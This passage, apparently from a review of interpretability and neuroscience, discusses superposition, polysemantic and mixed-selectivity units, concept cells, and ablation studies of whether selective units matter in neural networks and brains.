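Olah and colleagues found a possible cause of polysemantic units while tracing how GoogLeNet recognizes cars. One layer contains a unit that responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top. The connections to the next layer spread this car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, where the researchers had expected a more refined car unit. The network already had a unit for cars alone, so it could separate cars from dogs before it mixed them. Olah and colleagues think the mixing frees units for more important features, and that later layers can still recover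 the dog feature because cars and dogs rarely appear together.

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the geometry with colours. Two units have to represent red, green and blue. There is no room for three directions at right angles, so the three features point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

red = (1, 0), green = (−0.5, 0.87), blue = (−0.5, −0.87).

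The activity of the two units is the sum of the directions of the colours present. A later layer reads a colour back by multiplying this activity by the colour's direction, position by position, and adding up the results to get a score. It then replaces negative scores with zero, as ReLU does.

| Colours present | Activity of the two units | Scores for red, green and blue | Scores after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
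| Red | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Red and green | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one colour is present, the readout is exact. When two are present, it shows the right colours at half their strength. When all three are present, the directions cancel, so white gives the same readout as black. Superposition therefore depends on *sparsity*, meaning that only a few of the features are present at once.

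We can see how this makes units polysemantic by rotating the triangle by 30°. Red becomes (0.87, 0.5), green (−0.87, 0.5) and blue (0, −1). The overlaps between the features haven't changed, so the readout works as before. But the second unit now responds with 0.5 to red and 0.5 to green. If each colour can range from 0 to 1, the input that activates this unit most is red and green together, with a response of 1. The synthesized image would be yellow, although the network has no feature for yellow.

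With more units, the features interfere with each other less. If n features share d units and every direction has length 1, the largest overlap between any two directions is at least

√((n − d) / (d(n − 1))).

For three features and two units this is 0.5, which the triangle achieves. For 1,000 features and 100 units it is about 0.09, though suitable arrangements don't exist for every n and d. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also proved how many features can be present at once before the readout starts to misidentify them. When features are either on or off and their directions are well spread, this number grows roughly as √d if the readout has to work for every combination. If it only has to work for nearly all random combinations, the number can grow as fast as d/log n.

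How much the units can store also depends on the readout. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses two features that share a single dimension with activity h = a − b, where a and b are never negative and rarely both present. A readout with ReLU recovers a from max(0, h) and b from max(0, −h), with an error that vanishes as the features become rarer. A readout that can only scale h and add a constant leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Here, the unit's largest response shows only feature a, and an experimenter has to look for its most negative response to find b.

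### Other causes of polysemantic units

A polysemantic unit isn't proof of superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a network can have enough room for all its features and still spread each one over several units. Let two units respond as

u₁ = 0.6a + 0.8b and u₂ = 0.8a − 0.6b.

Features a and b have directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), which are at right angles, so the features don't interfere. A later layer recovers a exactly from 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the activations of the two units, even when both features are present. But the first unit responds to both features, so its synthesized image will be a blend. This is why Shi and colleagues define superposition by the directions of the features rather than by how single units respond. Their definition requires that the directions overlap and that one readout of a stated kind recover every feature to a stated accuracy.

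In principle, if a weighted sum recovered a feature perfectly whichever features were present, that would point to rotation instead of superposition. In practice, researchers don't have a list of a trained network's features, so they have to estimate them first, for example with sparse autoencoders, and the test result depends on that estimate.

Units can also become polysemantic by accident, which Shi and colleagues list as *incidental polysemanticity*. Training starts from random connection strengths, so a unit may happen to start with strong connections to two features. If training then strengthens whatever is already strongest, the unit may keep both features while other units go unused. For example, if 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 units at random, there are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of landing on the same unit. About five pairs will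 therefore share a unit, even though about nine tenths of the units are unused.

Although mixing can come from rotation or chance, some units respond to just one thing. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that under certain conditions every unit ends up responding to exactly one of the variables behind the data. The proof assumes that activations can't be negative, that the network keeps them as small as its task allows, and that the variables are never negative and usually small. In simulations with such data, units that couldn't go negative slowly aligned with single variables, while units without this limit stayed mixed. Firing rates can't be negative either, and brains need to save energy, so Zhou and Klindt offer this as a possible explanation of grandmother cells. But the proof also requires exactly as many units as variables, which is unlikely to hold in a brain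 or a large network.

### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, helps an animal follow rules and keep things in mind. Many of its neurons respond to odd combinations of what the animal sees, remembers and has to do, which has long puzzled physiologists. According to the review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues coined the term "mixed selectivity" for such neurons.

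In 2013, Rigotti's team analysed recordings from 237 of these neurons in two monkeys. In each trial, a monkey saw two different objects, one after the other, and had to remember them in order. In the recognition task, it then judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In the recall task, it saw three objects and had to look at the original two in the right order. Four possible first objects, three remaining second objects and two tasks gave 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions. One neuron responded mostly to A and D as second objects, but only in the recall task and only when C had come first.

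Mixed selectivity is *linear* if the response is a sum of separate contributions, as in the cat-and-car unit, and *nonlinear* if the effect of one variable depends on another. Only the nonlinear form gives a downstream neuron something new. Let a be 1 if the monkey saw object C and 0 if it saw D, and let b be 1 in the recall task and 0 in the recognition task. Suppose a downstream neuron should fire only for C in recognition and for D in recall.

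| Condition | a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D in recognition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C in recognition | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D in recall | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C in recall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

No weighted sum of a and b can do this with a threshold. Whatever the weights, the sums for the two middle rows add up to the same total as those for the top and bottom rows, so the two middle sums can't both be above the threshold while the other two are below it. Adding a neuron that responds to a + b doesn't help, because a + b is itself a weighted sum. Adding a neuron that responds to the product ab solves the problem, as the last column shows.

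Rigotti's team estimated how many of these yes-or-no divisions of the conditions a downstream neuron could make. With 24 conditions, there are 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million. The estimate approached this maximum as they added simulated neurons modelled on the recorded ones, but stayed below 2⁸, or 256, for simulated neurons that each responded to only one variable. In the recall task, the estimate based on the recorded neurons fell when the monkeys made mistakes, and differences in firing rate or in the number of trials didn't explain this. The fall fits the idea that the animals rely on the mixing, but it could also be a side effect of another problem in those trials, such as a lapse of attention.

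The usual way of testing neurons can miss this kind of selectivity completely. If a neuron fires 20 spikes per second for C in recall and for D in recognition, and none in the other two conditions, its average is 10 in both tasks and 10 for both objects. An experimenter who compares only these averages will conclude that it responds to neither variable. The team added noise to the recordings to remove all such differences, and could still work out the task and the objects from the pattern of firing across the group.

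Later results don't agree on how common nonlinear mixing is. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity* reports that physiologists have found only marginal linear mixing. But *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* found only limited nonlinear selectivity in either area. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that when monkeys compared numbers, some prefrontal neurons responded to various combinations of number and decision, while others responded to only one of the two. The amount of mixing may well depend on the task, since a neuron can only show mixed selectivity for variables that the experimenter varies.

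### Concept cells

Some neurons in the human brain look like the opposite of units that respond to several unrelated things. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in patients with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures begin, often in the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory. Fine wires at the tips of the electrodes can also record single neurons. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported neurons there that responded to very different pictures of the same person or place. *Perceptual and contextual awareness* describes one that responded to seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places. Such neurons, now called *concept cells*, can also respond to a person's written or spoken name.

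According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, the Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the sitcom *Friends*, but didn't respond when Aniston appeared beside Brad Pitt, her former husband. It therefore fails the strict test for a grandmother cell, and *The Value of Failure in Science* quotes a report that Quian Quiroga doesn't regard concept cells as grandmother cells in the original sense.

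The procedure for finding these cells also limits what researchers can conclude about them. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes a screening session of about half an hour, in which the patient sees roughly 100 pictures six times each. The researchers then use the pictures that evoked a response in further tests. A neuron that responds to one picture out of 100 is selective among those pictures, but the patient knows many thousands of people, places and things, and the neuron may also respond to some that were not shown.

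Suppose a patient knows 20,000 things and a cell responds to 100 of them, or 0.5%. If researchers show the patient 100 pictures of these things, chosen at random, the chance that the cell responds to none is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%, and the chance that it responds to exactly one is about 30%. A true grandmother cell responds to only one of the 20,000 things, so the chance that its picture is among the 100 is 0.5%. If both kinds of cell were equally common, a cell that responded to exactly one picture would be about 60 times as likely to be the broader kind as a grandmother cell. Most concept cells therefore probably respond to many things that researchers haven't tested.

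The calculation probably overestimates the number, because the pictures aren't random. Rey and colleagues note that researchers choose them to suit each patient, and that these neurons prefer personally relevant pictures. A cell may therefore respond to a larger share of the screening pictures than of everything the patient knows. The choice of pictures also affects which cells appear unresponsive. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* describes 314 units that responded to exactly one picture, 86 of which also responded to the matching written name. It adds that any of the unresponsive units might also have proved selective if the right concept had been among the pictures.

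Recording can also make neurons look polysemantic when they aren't. A wire often picks up several cells at once, and researchers separate them by the shapes of their spikes. In one of Rey and colleagues' recordings, one cell responded to a picture of Vladimir Putin and another, on the same wire, to the Taj Mahal. Counted as one cell, they would have looked like a unit with two unrelated preferences. On another wire, a signal responded to pictures of both the patient and his daughter, but the team couldn't separate the cells that contributed to it. The signal could come from one cell that responds to the family, or from two cells that each respond to one person. This ambiguity also affects searches like Wang and Ponce's, where a recording site is often a small cluster of cells.

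### Does "polysemantic" mean the same in both fields?

Zhou and Klindt treat mixed selectivity and polysemanticity as the same property, in which a unit responds to a combination of underlying variables. This works for linear combinations like the cat-and-car unit, but not for the neuron that responds to the product ab. That neuron fires only when object C and the recall task occur together, so the phrase "C in the recall task" describes it completely. No such phrase covers a polysemantic unit, which responds to each of several unrelated things alone. A neuron can therefore have mixed selectivity without being polysemantic.

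In the monkey experiment, the researchers chose the variables, which were objects and tasks, so they could say exactly which ones a neuron mixed. Whether a unit is "polysemantic", by contrast, depends on whether an observer sees a connection between the things that activate it. Someone who has never heard of *Friends* would call the Aniston neuron polysemantic, while a fan might say that it responds to the cast. Four weeks before Prince William and Kate Middleton married, Rey and colleagues recorded a neuron that responded to both of them. Anyone who hadn't followed the news would have thought the two were unrelated.

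Selectivity scores also depend on the list of concepts used to compute them. Knauer and Rodner's index, for example, is the share of a unit's associations that belongs to the concept it is most strongly associated with. If the "something underwater" unit is equally associated with turtles, divers, whales and sharks and with nothing else, it scores 0.25. If the list instead has a single entry for underwater scenes, the same unit scores 1.

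An observer can test a proposed connection on new inputs, though. If the underwater unit responds to underwater scenes, it should respond to a coral reef with no animals in it, and much less to a turtle on a beach. If the Aniston neuron responds to the cast of *Friends*, it should respond to the other actors too. When such predictions fail, "polysemantic" is the better description, unless someone finds another connection.

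### Selectivity in larger networks

If units become polysemantic because a network has too few of them, units in larger networks might be more selective. But a larger network may also learn more features, which would take up the extra units. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* that both may be true, for different units.

They looked for units, which they call *Rosetta Neurons*, that recur in independently trained networks. They ran the same text, about 10 million words and pieces of words, through two language models and correlated the activations of every unit in one with those of every unit in the other. Two units counted as a match if each correlated most strongly with the other. They did the same for image networks, using 50,000 generated images. The language models ranged from roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters,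 and the image networks from 80 million to 5 billion.

The number of matched units grew approximately as N^α, where N is the total number of units and α is between about 0.5 and 0.7. A network with ten times as many units therefore has about three to five times as many matched ones, and their share falls to between a third and a half of what it was. Untrained networks produced very few matches and no such trend.

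The matched units also became more selective as networks grew, while the rest didn't. For language models, Dravid and colleagues measured whether a unit's output connections favour a few words far more than all others. In Pythia models, the average score rose with model size for matched units and stayed near zero for the rest. For image networks, they showed the AI model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a unit most and asked whether the images reflected a single visual feature. The proportion of units whose images did rose with network size among matched units and fell among the rest.

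The test on images can't rule out polysemantic units. The cat-and-car unit would pass it, since its top 111 photographs all show cats. The trend is still informative if this error is about equally common in small and large networks, but nobody knows whether it is. The measure for language models avoids the problem by using the unit's output connections instead of its inputs, so it doesn't show which inputs activate the unit. Dravid and colleagues describe both measures as proxies suitable for comparing populations.

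Their explanation is that features compete for units. They assume that the importance of a feature falls with its rank k as k^(−β), and that a network has a limited budget, proportional to N, for keeping features apart. The best way to spend it gives the feature of rank k a purity of

s = (k₀/k)^β − 1

up to the cutoff k₀, and zero beyond it, where k₀ grows as N^(1/β). Let β = 2 and k₀ = 100, and suppose that a feature needs a purity of 3 for its unit to match one in another network. The top 50 features qualify. With four times as many units, k₀ doubles to 200, and the top 100 features qualify. The feature of rank 50 also becomes purer, rising from 3 to 15. The number of matched units has doubled while the total has quadrupled, which corresponds to α = 0.5. The model thus reproduces both trends, but Dravid and colleagues didn't derive its assumptions from how networks actually learn.

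They also tested one unit on labelled data, which is a stricter check than looking at its top examples. A matched unit in a Pythia model seemed to respond to the programming language JavaScript. They used its activations to pick functions from a large collection in several languages, selecting as much text as there was JavaScript in the collection. The unit scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines how much of the selection was JavaScript with how much of the collection's JavaScript it included. An unmatched unit whose strongest examples also looked like JavaScript scored only 0.09, barely better than the 0.06 of a random selection. But the collection contained only computer code, so the test doesn't show whether the matched unit also responds to something unrelated in ordinary prose.

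These results may help explain why Zimmermann and colleagues, who chose units at random, didn't find larger image networks easier to understand. If matched units make up a smaller share of larger networks, a random sample will contain fewer of them. The average unit can then stay as hard to interpret, or become harder, while the most selective units improve.

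## Does a selective unit matter to what the system does?

The unit that Dravid and colleagues tested picked out JavaScript almost perfectly from a collection of computer code. The language model still may not need the unit to handle JavaScript, because other units may carry the same information or later layers may barely use this one. To find out, researchers have to silence or remove the unit (*ablation*), or activate it artificially, and see what changes in the system's output or behaviour.

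### The class selectivity index

Most of the experiments on image networks use a measure that Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted from neuroscience. They averaged each unit's activation over all the test images of each class. If μ₁ is the highest of these class means and μ₂ is the mean over all the other classes, the selectivity index is

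(μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂).

A unit that averages 4 for cats and 1 for everything else scores (4 − 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.6. A unit with the same average for every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1.

Quite different units can have the same index. With ten classes, the unit above might average 1 for each of the other nine, or 3.6 for cars and 0.675 for each of the remaining eight. The index is 0.6 in both cases, although in the second the unit responds to cars almost as strongly as to cats. Dividing all of a unit's activations by 100 also leaves its index unchanged, even if the unit then has hardly any effect on the next layer.

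The index also does not show whether a network needs the unit. For example, a network might distinguish eight classes with 24 units, three for each class. Each unit responds only to its own class, so its index is 1, and the network chooses the class whose units are most active. If we remove any one unit, the network still makes no mistakes, because two other units respond to the same class.

Another network could distinguish the same eight classes with only three units. Each unit gives 1 for half of the classes and 0 for the rest, and the combination identifies the class, just as three binary digits identify a number from 0 to 7. For each unit, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 3/7, so the index is only 0.4. If we remove one unit, the network can no longer tell each class from one other class, and accuracy falls to 50%. The network depends heavily on each of its units, although they are much less selective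 than the dispensable ones.

### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues tested whether a unit's selectivity predicts its importance in three trained networks: a small network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer network that sorts the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They set one unit at a time (a whole channel in the two larger networks) to zero for all images and measured how much the network's error on test images increased.

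In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. Removing a highly selective unit often made almost no difference. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage than removing unselective ones. The selective units in the ImageNet network were also no more important than the others.

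Units in later layers were more selective, and removing them did less damage, so pooling the layers would by itself produce some negative correlation between selectivity and damage. Morcos and colleagues therefore also analysed each layer separately. They found that the negative relationship came mostly from the early layers, and that selectivity and damage were unrelated in the later ones. They got similar results when they replaced the selectivity index with mutual information, which also counts information a unit carries about several classes.

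These results depend on how a unit is removed. Suppose a unit averages 10 for cats and 0 for nine other classes. Setting it to zero changes nothing for nine tenths of the images, because the unit was already inactive for them. Holding it at its overall average of 1 would add a weak, false cat signal to all of those images. When Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods on CIFAR-10, holding units at their averages did more damage than setting them to zero.

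The damage also depends on the network. The same team trained 200 networks of identical design on the same photographs. As they removed more units, the five networks that had done best on new photographs kept their accuracy better than the five that had done worst. Networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, which they could only memorize, also lost accuracy faster than those trained on correct labels. An ablation therefore measures how much a particular network relies on a unit, and another network might not need a similar unit.

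A unit's connection strengths may predict its importance even if its selectivity doesn't. According to Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, the sum of the absolute values of a unit's weights is one of the best predictors of its importance. This sum was unrelated to selectivity in the ImageNet network and negatively related to it in the CIFAR-10 network.

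Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units, or searching for the inputs that activate single units most, may be misleading. However, they measured selectivity only for classes. A unit that detects fur might be essential for telling mammals from vehicles, yet have a low class selectivity index because many classes have fur. A 2018 study by Ukita suggests that the kind of selectivity matters. In networks that classify images, removing units with strong preferences for one orientation did more damage than removing units with weak preferences.

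### Damage to particular classes

Removing a unit can have a large effect on one class but little effect on overall accuracy. Suppose a network sorts photographs into 1,000 equally common classes and can't recognize goldfish without a certain unit. Removing that unit lowers overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Even that loss could disappear if the network also stopped mistaking other fish for goldfish.

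Bolei Zhou and colleagues examined this possibility later in 2018. *Selectivity Considered Harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) summarizes their results as showing that removing class-selective units reduced accuracy for specific classes, but gains in other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged. The class that lost accuracy wasn't always the one the unit preferred, so a researcher who predicted the deficit from the unit's preferred stimulus would sometimes have been wrong.

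Zhou's team compared each unit's selectivity with the largest loss of accuracy that its removal caused in any class. Barrett and colleagues describe the correlation as significant but weak, at about −0.22; the sign is apparently negative because a loss is counted as a negative change. Some highly selective units were critical for individual classes, but many were unimportant. With many classes, at least one will probably do noticeably worse by chance whichever unit is removed, and this noise could partly hide a stronger relationship.

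Removing several units together addresses redundancy more directly than removing one at a time. In the 24-unit network, removing one cat unit has no effect, but removing all three leaves the network with no positive evidence of cats. In 2018, Amjad and colleagues confirmed that selectivity didn't predict the damage from removing single units. When they removed units cumulatively, however, selectivity appeared to be mildly beneficial.

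Experiments on language have also had mixed results. Dalvi and colleagues found that removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. But Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, report that removing a well-known "sentiment neuron", which tracks whether a product review is positive or negative, barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment.

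Some interpretable units do affect the output. Leavitt and Morcos praise a 2019 study in which David Bau and colleagues identified sets of units in image generators and manipulated them to control whether windows or people appeared in the pictures. Bau's group reported in 2020 that manipulating interpretable units also affected what networks did. These results are consistent with the weak correlations, which describe the average relationship across all units. A network can contain some units that control windows and many others that are equally selective but make no difference to the output.

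### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation has a more basic limitation, which Leavitt and Morcos point out in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*. The rest of the network learned its connections while the unit was present. Removing the unit afterwards doesn't show whether the network could have learned the task without it. They therefore changed the training instead, and made the network minimize

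classification error − αS,

where S is the average selectivity index, taken over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A negative α penalizes selectivity. With α = −2, for example, the penalty is 0.8 when S is 0.4 and 0.2 when S is 0.1. They left out the output layer, whose units have to be selective for classes.

In ResNet20, a network trained on CIFAR-10, reducing average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 had no effect on test accuracy. Reducing it by a factor of about 20, almost to zero, lowered accuracy by only about 2%. In ResNet18, trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy in all the networks tested, even when the increase in selectivity was small.

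The penalty might only have moved the selectivity from single units to combinations of units. A weighted sum of units that each respond to several things can still respond to just one of them, as in the earlier example of two features spread over two units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by looking for the most selective weighted sums in each layer, and found that the penalty had reduced their selectivity as well.

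The experiment is good evidence that image networks don't need class-selective units in their inner layers. It is weaker evidence about whether an ordinary network uses the selective units it has, because a network may rely on units that it could have learned to do without. Researchers have to intervene in a particular network to find out what it relies on.

### Selective units early in training

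If networks can do without class-selective units, it is puzzling that they learn them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) tracked the selectivity index while ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 90 *epochs*, or passes through the training photographs. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it fell in the first three of the network's four main blocks but stayed high in the last.

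The team removed units from one block at a time, starting with the most selective or in random order. In the first three blocks of the fully trained network, removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing units at random. In the last block, it did more damage, which makes sense because these units lie close to the class decision. When the team repeated the test at earlier stages of training, removing selective units was more harmful than it was later, though this trend was unclear in one block. Even at those earlier stages, removing random units from the first three blocks did more damage than removing selective ones.

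They then penalized selectivity in those three blocks at different times. A strong penalty (α = −20) throughout training significantly reduced the network's final accuracy. When the same penalty began after the first epoch, the network did about as well as an ordinary one. Ranadive and colleagues suggest that class-selective units provide a crude shortcut while the network is still nearly linear, and that most of those in the trained network are left over from this phase.

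This explanation fits the timing, but the evidence isn't conclusive. A penalty as strong as −20 could disrupt learning in the first epoch because the network has learned so little by then. A penalty of −1 made little difference whenever it began. Strongly rewarding selectivity in the first few epochs also impaired learning. Ranadive and colleagues infer that networks naturally learn roughly the right amount of selectivity, but any strong additional goal might impair learning that early.

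The result is a reason for caution when interpreting preferred stimuli in trained networks. A unit in an intermediate layer may clearly prefer one class because of how the network began to learn, even though that preference now contributes little to what the network does.

### Removing and driving face units

Since 2018, researchers have increasingly removed whole groups of units that prefer a category and tested recognition of that category separately. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle studied networks that learned from unlabeled photographs and developed units selective for faces, bodies, scenes and words. Removing the units for different categories caused different recognition deficits, as damage to different parts of the visual cortex can.

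In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) took an existing model that processes images, sound and text, assigned its units to positions on an imaginary sheet, and trained it further so that neighbouring units responded similarly. They then located face-selective units using the same videos that neuroscientists use to locate face areas in people.

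Suppressing the 10% of units most selective for faces in the vision part of the model almost completely eliminated its ability to identify faces. Its accuracy for bodies, scenes and objects stayed largely the same. Suppressing the units selective for bodies, scenes or objects reduced face identification only modestly, which rules out the possibility that any damage would affect faces first.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also pushed 15% of the face units towards their response to faces, and the model then classified nearly every image as a face. Doing the same to units for the other categories had similar but much weaker effects. They conclude that the face units are both necessary and sufficient for the model to perceive faces. The suppression experiment supports necessity well. The evidence for sufficiency is harder to interpret, since a strong artificial push may produce patterns of activity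 that no photograph would.

These experiments are compatible with Morcos and colleagues' findings. If a unit contributes only to recognizing faces, and other units can replace it, removing it alone will hardly affect overall accuracy, but removing the whole group will abolish face recognition. The 2018 experiments therefore show that a unit's class selectivity is a poor guide to its individual importance, but they don't show that selective units are useless as a group. It is less clear how far the face result applies to other categories and networks, because AlKhamissi and colleagues chose faces as the clearest case and had trained the model to group similar units together.

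The label "face-selective" also covers very different units. It usually applies to any unit that responds more to faces than to other categories, whether the unit ignores everything else or responds to everything and only slightly more to faces. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) compared the responses of such units in 36 trained networks with brain scans of eight people, using 515 photographs that all eight had seen. In the brain's main face area, the median correlation between one person's responses and another's was 0.98 after a correction for noise. Even the best network's face units fell 0.32 short of the agreement between people.

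Dipani and Ratan Murty then tested whether the selective units mattered for predicting the scans. For each network, they fitted a model that predicted the brain's responses from the activations of all the units in a layer. They fitted it again without the category-selective units, and again with only those units. The selective units were neither necessary nor sufficient for good predictions. The rest of the layer evidently carries similar information.

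*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites this study and Morcos and colleagues as evidence that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of its importance for the task. But the removal test measured how well the networks predict brain scans, not how well they recognize images. The prediction was also fitted again after the units were removed, which let the remaining units compensate for the missing ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the face units without retraining the later layers, so those layers couldn't learn to compensate. A network could therefore depend on its face units to recognize faces even if a newly fitted readout could do without them.

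### Stimulating and silencing the brain

Barrett and colleagues note that removing single neurons is technically difficult in a living brain, though methods that use light to control selected cells may change this. Most experiments instead stimulate or silence a patch of tissue containing many neurons. The evidence is therefore about regions in which many cells share a preference, rather than about single cells.

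Stimulation experiments provide evidence that face-selective neurons matter to face perception. Afraz and colleagues (2006) reported that electrically stimulating the inferotemporal cortex influenced how monkeys categorized faces. Parvizi and colleagues (2012) found that stimulating face-selective regions in people distorted their perception of faces. Moeller and colleagues (2017) examined how stimulating face patches affects the perception of faces and objects. Hu and colleagues conclude from such studies that face-selective neurons are causally involved in perceiving faces, but add that this does not settle what the neurons compute or how other regions use the result.

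Testing objects as well as faces matters because Vinken and colleagues found that face cells respond to some other objects. If stimulation changed only the perception of faces, that would support calling the patch a face area, but if it also changed the perception of round objects, the patch might represent shapes common in faces. Electrical stimulation activates cells near the electrode regardless of their tuning, so neighbours with other preferences could contribute to either result.

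Interventions that have no lasting effect are hard to interpret too. Hu and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment by Li and colleagues in which mice had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, neural activity in a frontal area on both sides of the brain predicted the movement. When the team briefly silenced the area on one side, its activity was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity hadn't recovered by the end of the wait.

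Either side of the area could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, so an experimenter who silenced only one side might have concluded that the area didn't matter to the plan. This is *redundancy*, since both sides carry the plan all along. It resembles the 24-unit network, except that the two sides of the brain also correct each other.

Another possibility is *compensation*, in which one part of the system does more only after another part fails. Suppose unit A contributes 5 to a score, and a later unit B adds whatever is needed to reach 6. Normally, B adds 1. If we remove A, B adds 6 and the score doesn't change, even though A had contributed five sixths of it. Hu and colleagues cite a 2024 study of language models by Rushing and Nanda, who removed attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Later components partly compensated for the loss,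 by an amount that varied from one input to the next.

Positive results can also mislead. In 2015, Otchy and colleagues reported that temporarily silencing a brain region involved in zebra finch song immediately disrupted singing. But after permanent damage to the same region, the birds recovered their song. This suggests that the song doesn't depend on information from the region, and that sudden silencing interferes with downstream circuits.

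A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose a song circuit's response is

r = max(0, a + b − 10),

where b is the song pattern, which varies between 0 and 5, and a is a constant input of 10 from another region. The response equals b, so the bird sings normally. If we silence the other region, a falls to 0. Then a + b never exceeds 5, and the response stays at 0. The song disappears, although the region carried no information about it. If the circuit gradually becomes more excitable, so that its threshold falls from 10 to 0, the response equals b again and the song returns.

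In this model, the temporary result wrongly suggests that the region represents the song. In a real brain, the recovery could also be misleading, because other areas may learn to do the missing region's job after permanent damage. Recording the downstream circuit during and after the silencing helps distinguish these explanations. If the circuit first falls silent and then resumes its old pattern without retraining, loss of constant input is the more likely cause.

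### What tuning can reveal about an algorithm

Ablation tests whether a system needs a unit, but Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, defend studying single neurons because their tuning can reveal how a brain solves a problem. A network can usually spread the same information across its neurons in many ways. They argue that the arrangement in brains isn't arbitrary, because the limits that Zhou and Klindt considered, non-negative firing rates and the need to save energy (here on connections as well as firing), often favour a particular arrangement, which shows up in the tuning of individual neurons.

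Their basic example has two neurons that encode two variables, x and y, each between −1 and 1. One arrangement assigns x to one neuron and y to the other. A mixed arrangement assigns (x + y)/√2 to one and (x − y)/√2 to the other. Both arrangements carry the same information, but each neuron needs a constant baseline to keep its firing rate from going negative. With separate variables, the baseline must be at least 1. In the mixed arrangement, it must be at least √2, or about 1.41, if x and y can both be extreme at once.

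We can measure energy use as the average squared firing rate, summed over both neurons. The table shows energy use when all pairs of x and y are equally common, and when x and y are never both extreme (|x| + |y| is at most 1).

| Pairs of x and y that occur | One variable per neuron | Mixed neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| Only pairs with \|x\| + \|y\| up to 1 | 2.33 | 1.33 |

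Encoding one variable per neuron is more efficient when all pairs of values occur, but mixed neurons are more efficient when the extremes never occur together. Whittington and Dorrell likewise note that this specialization emerges only when the variables can take nearly all combinations of values. A neuron's tuning may therefore reflect both the variables a brain needs and how they occur together in the animal's world.

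Their second example concerns how a network solves a task. The network has to sort four points into two classes. In the x and y directions, the points in each class lie at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate the classes. In a third direction, z, one class lies above the other by a distance Δ. If Δ is large, the network learns to use z, and two neurons are enough. If Δ is small, it learns a separate neuron for each of the four points. Whittington and Dorrell show that differences in energy use can explain the switch, presumably because amplifying a small Δ takes strong connections.

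An experimenter could tell which method the network had learned by looking at its neurons. A neuron responds to both points in a class when Δ is large, but to only one when Δ is small. If the experimenter reported only the point that each neuron responded to most strongly, the two methods could look alike.

Whittington and Dorrell also give cases from real brains. *Place cells* fire when a rat is in one place, while *grid cells* fire at many places that form a regular pattern. When researchers compress the activity of each population into a few dimensions, the two look very similar. The tuning of single cells reveals the difference, which helped researchers develop separate theories of what the two populations do. Whittington and Dorrell concede that the comparison is slightly unfair, because other analyses of the populations would also reveal the difference.

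Whittington and Dorrell's argument is compatible with the ablation results. A neuron's tuning can be a reliable sign of the method a brain uses even if losing that neuron would have little effect because the brain has many others like it. The task may also leave a network free to use selective or unselective units, as Leavitt and Morcos found, while a brain's limited resources favour one of them. But researchers can infer the method from tuning only if they know the relevant constraints and have worked out which tuning each method would produce. Whittington and Dorrell admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated". They think vision needs much more work, because researchers don't know the algorithm it uses and often don't even know the task.

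## Do preferred inputs explain the units of language models?

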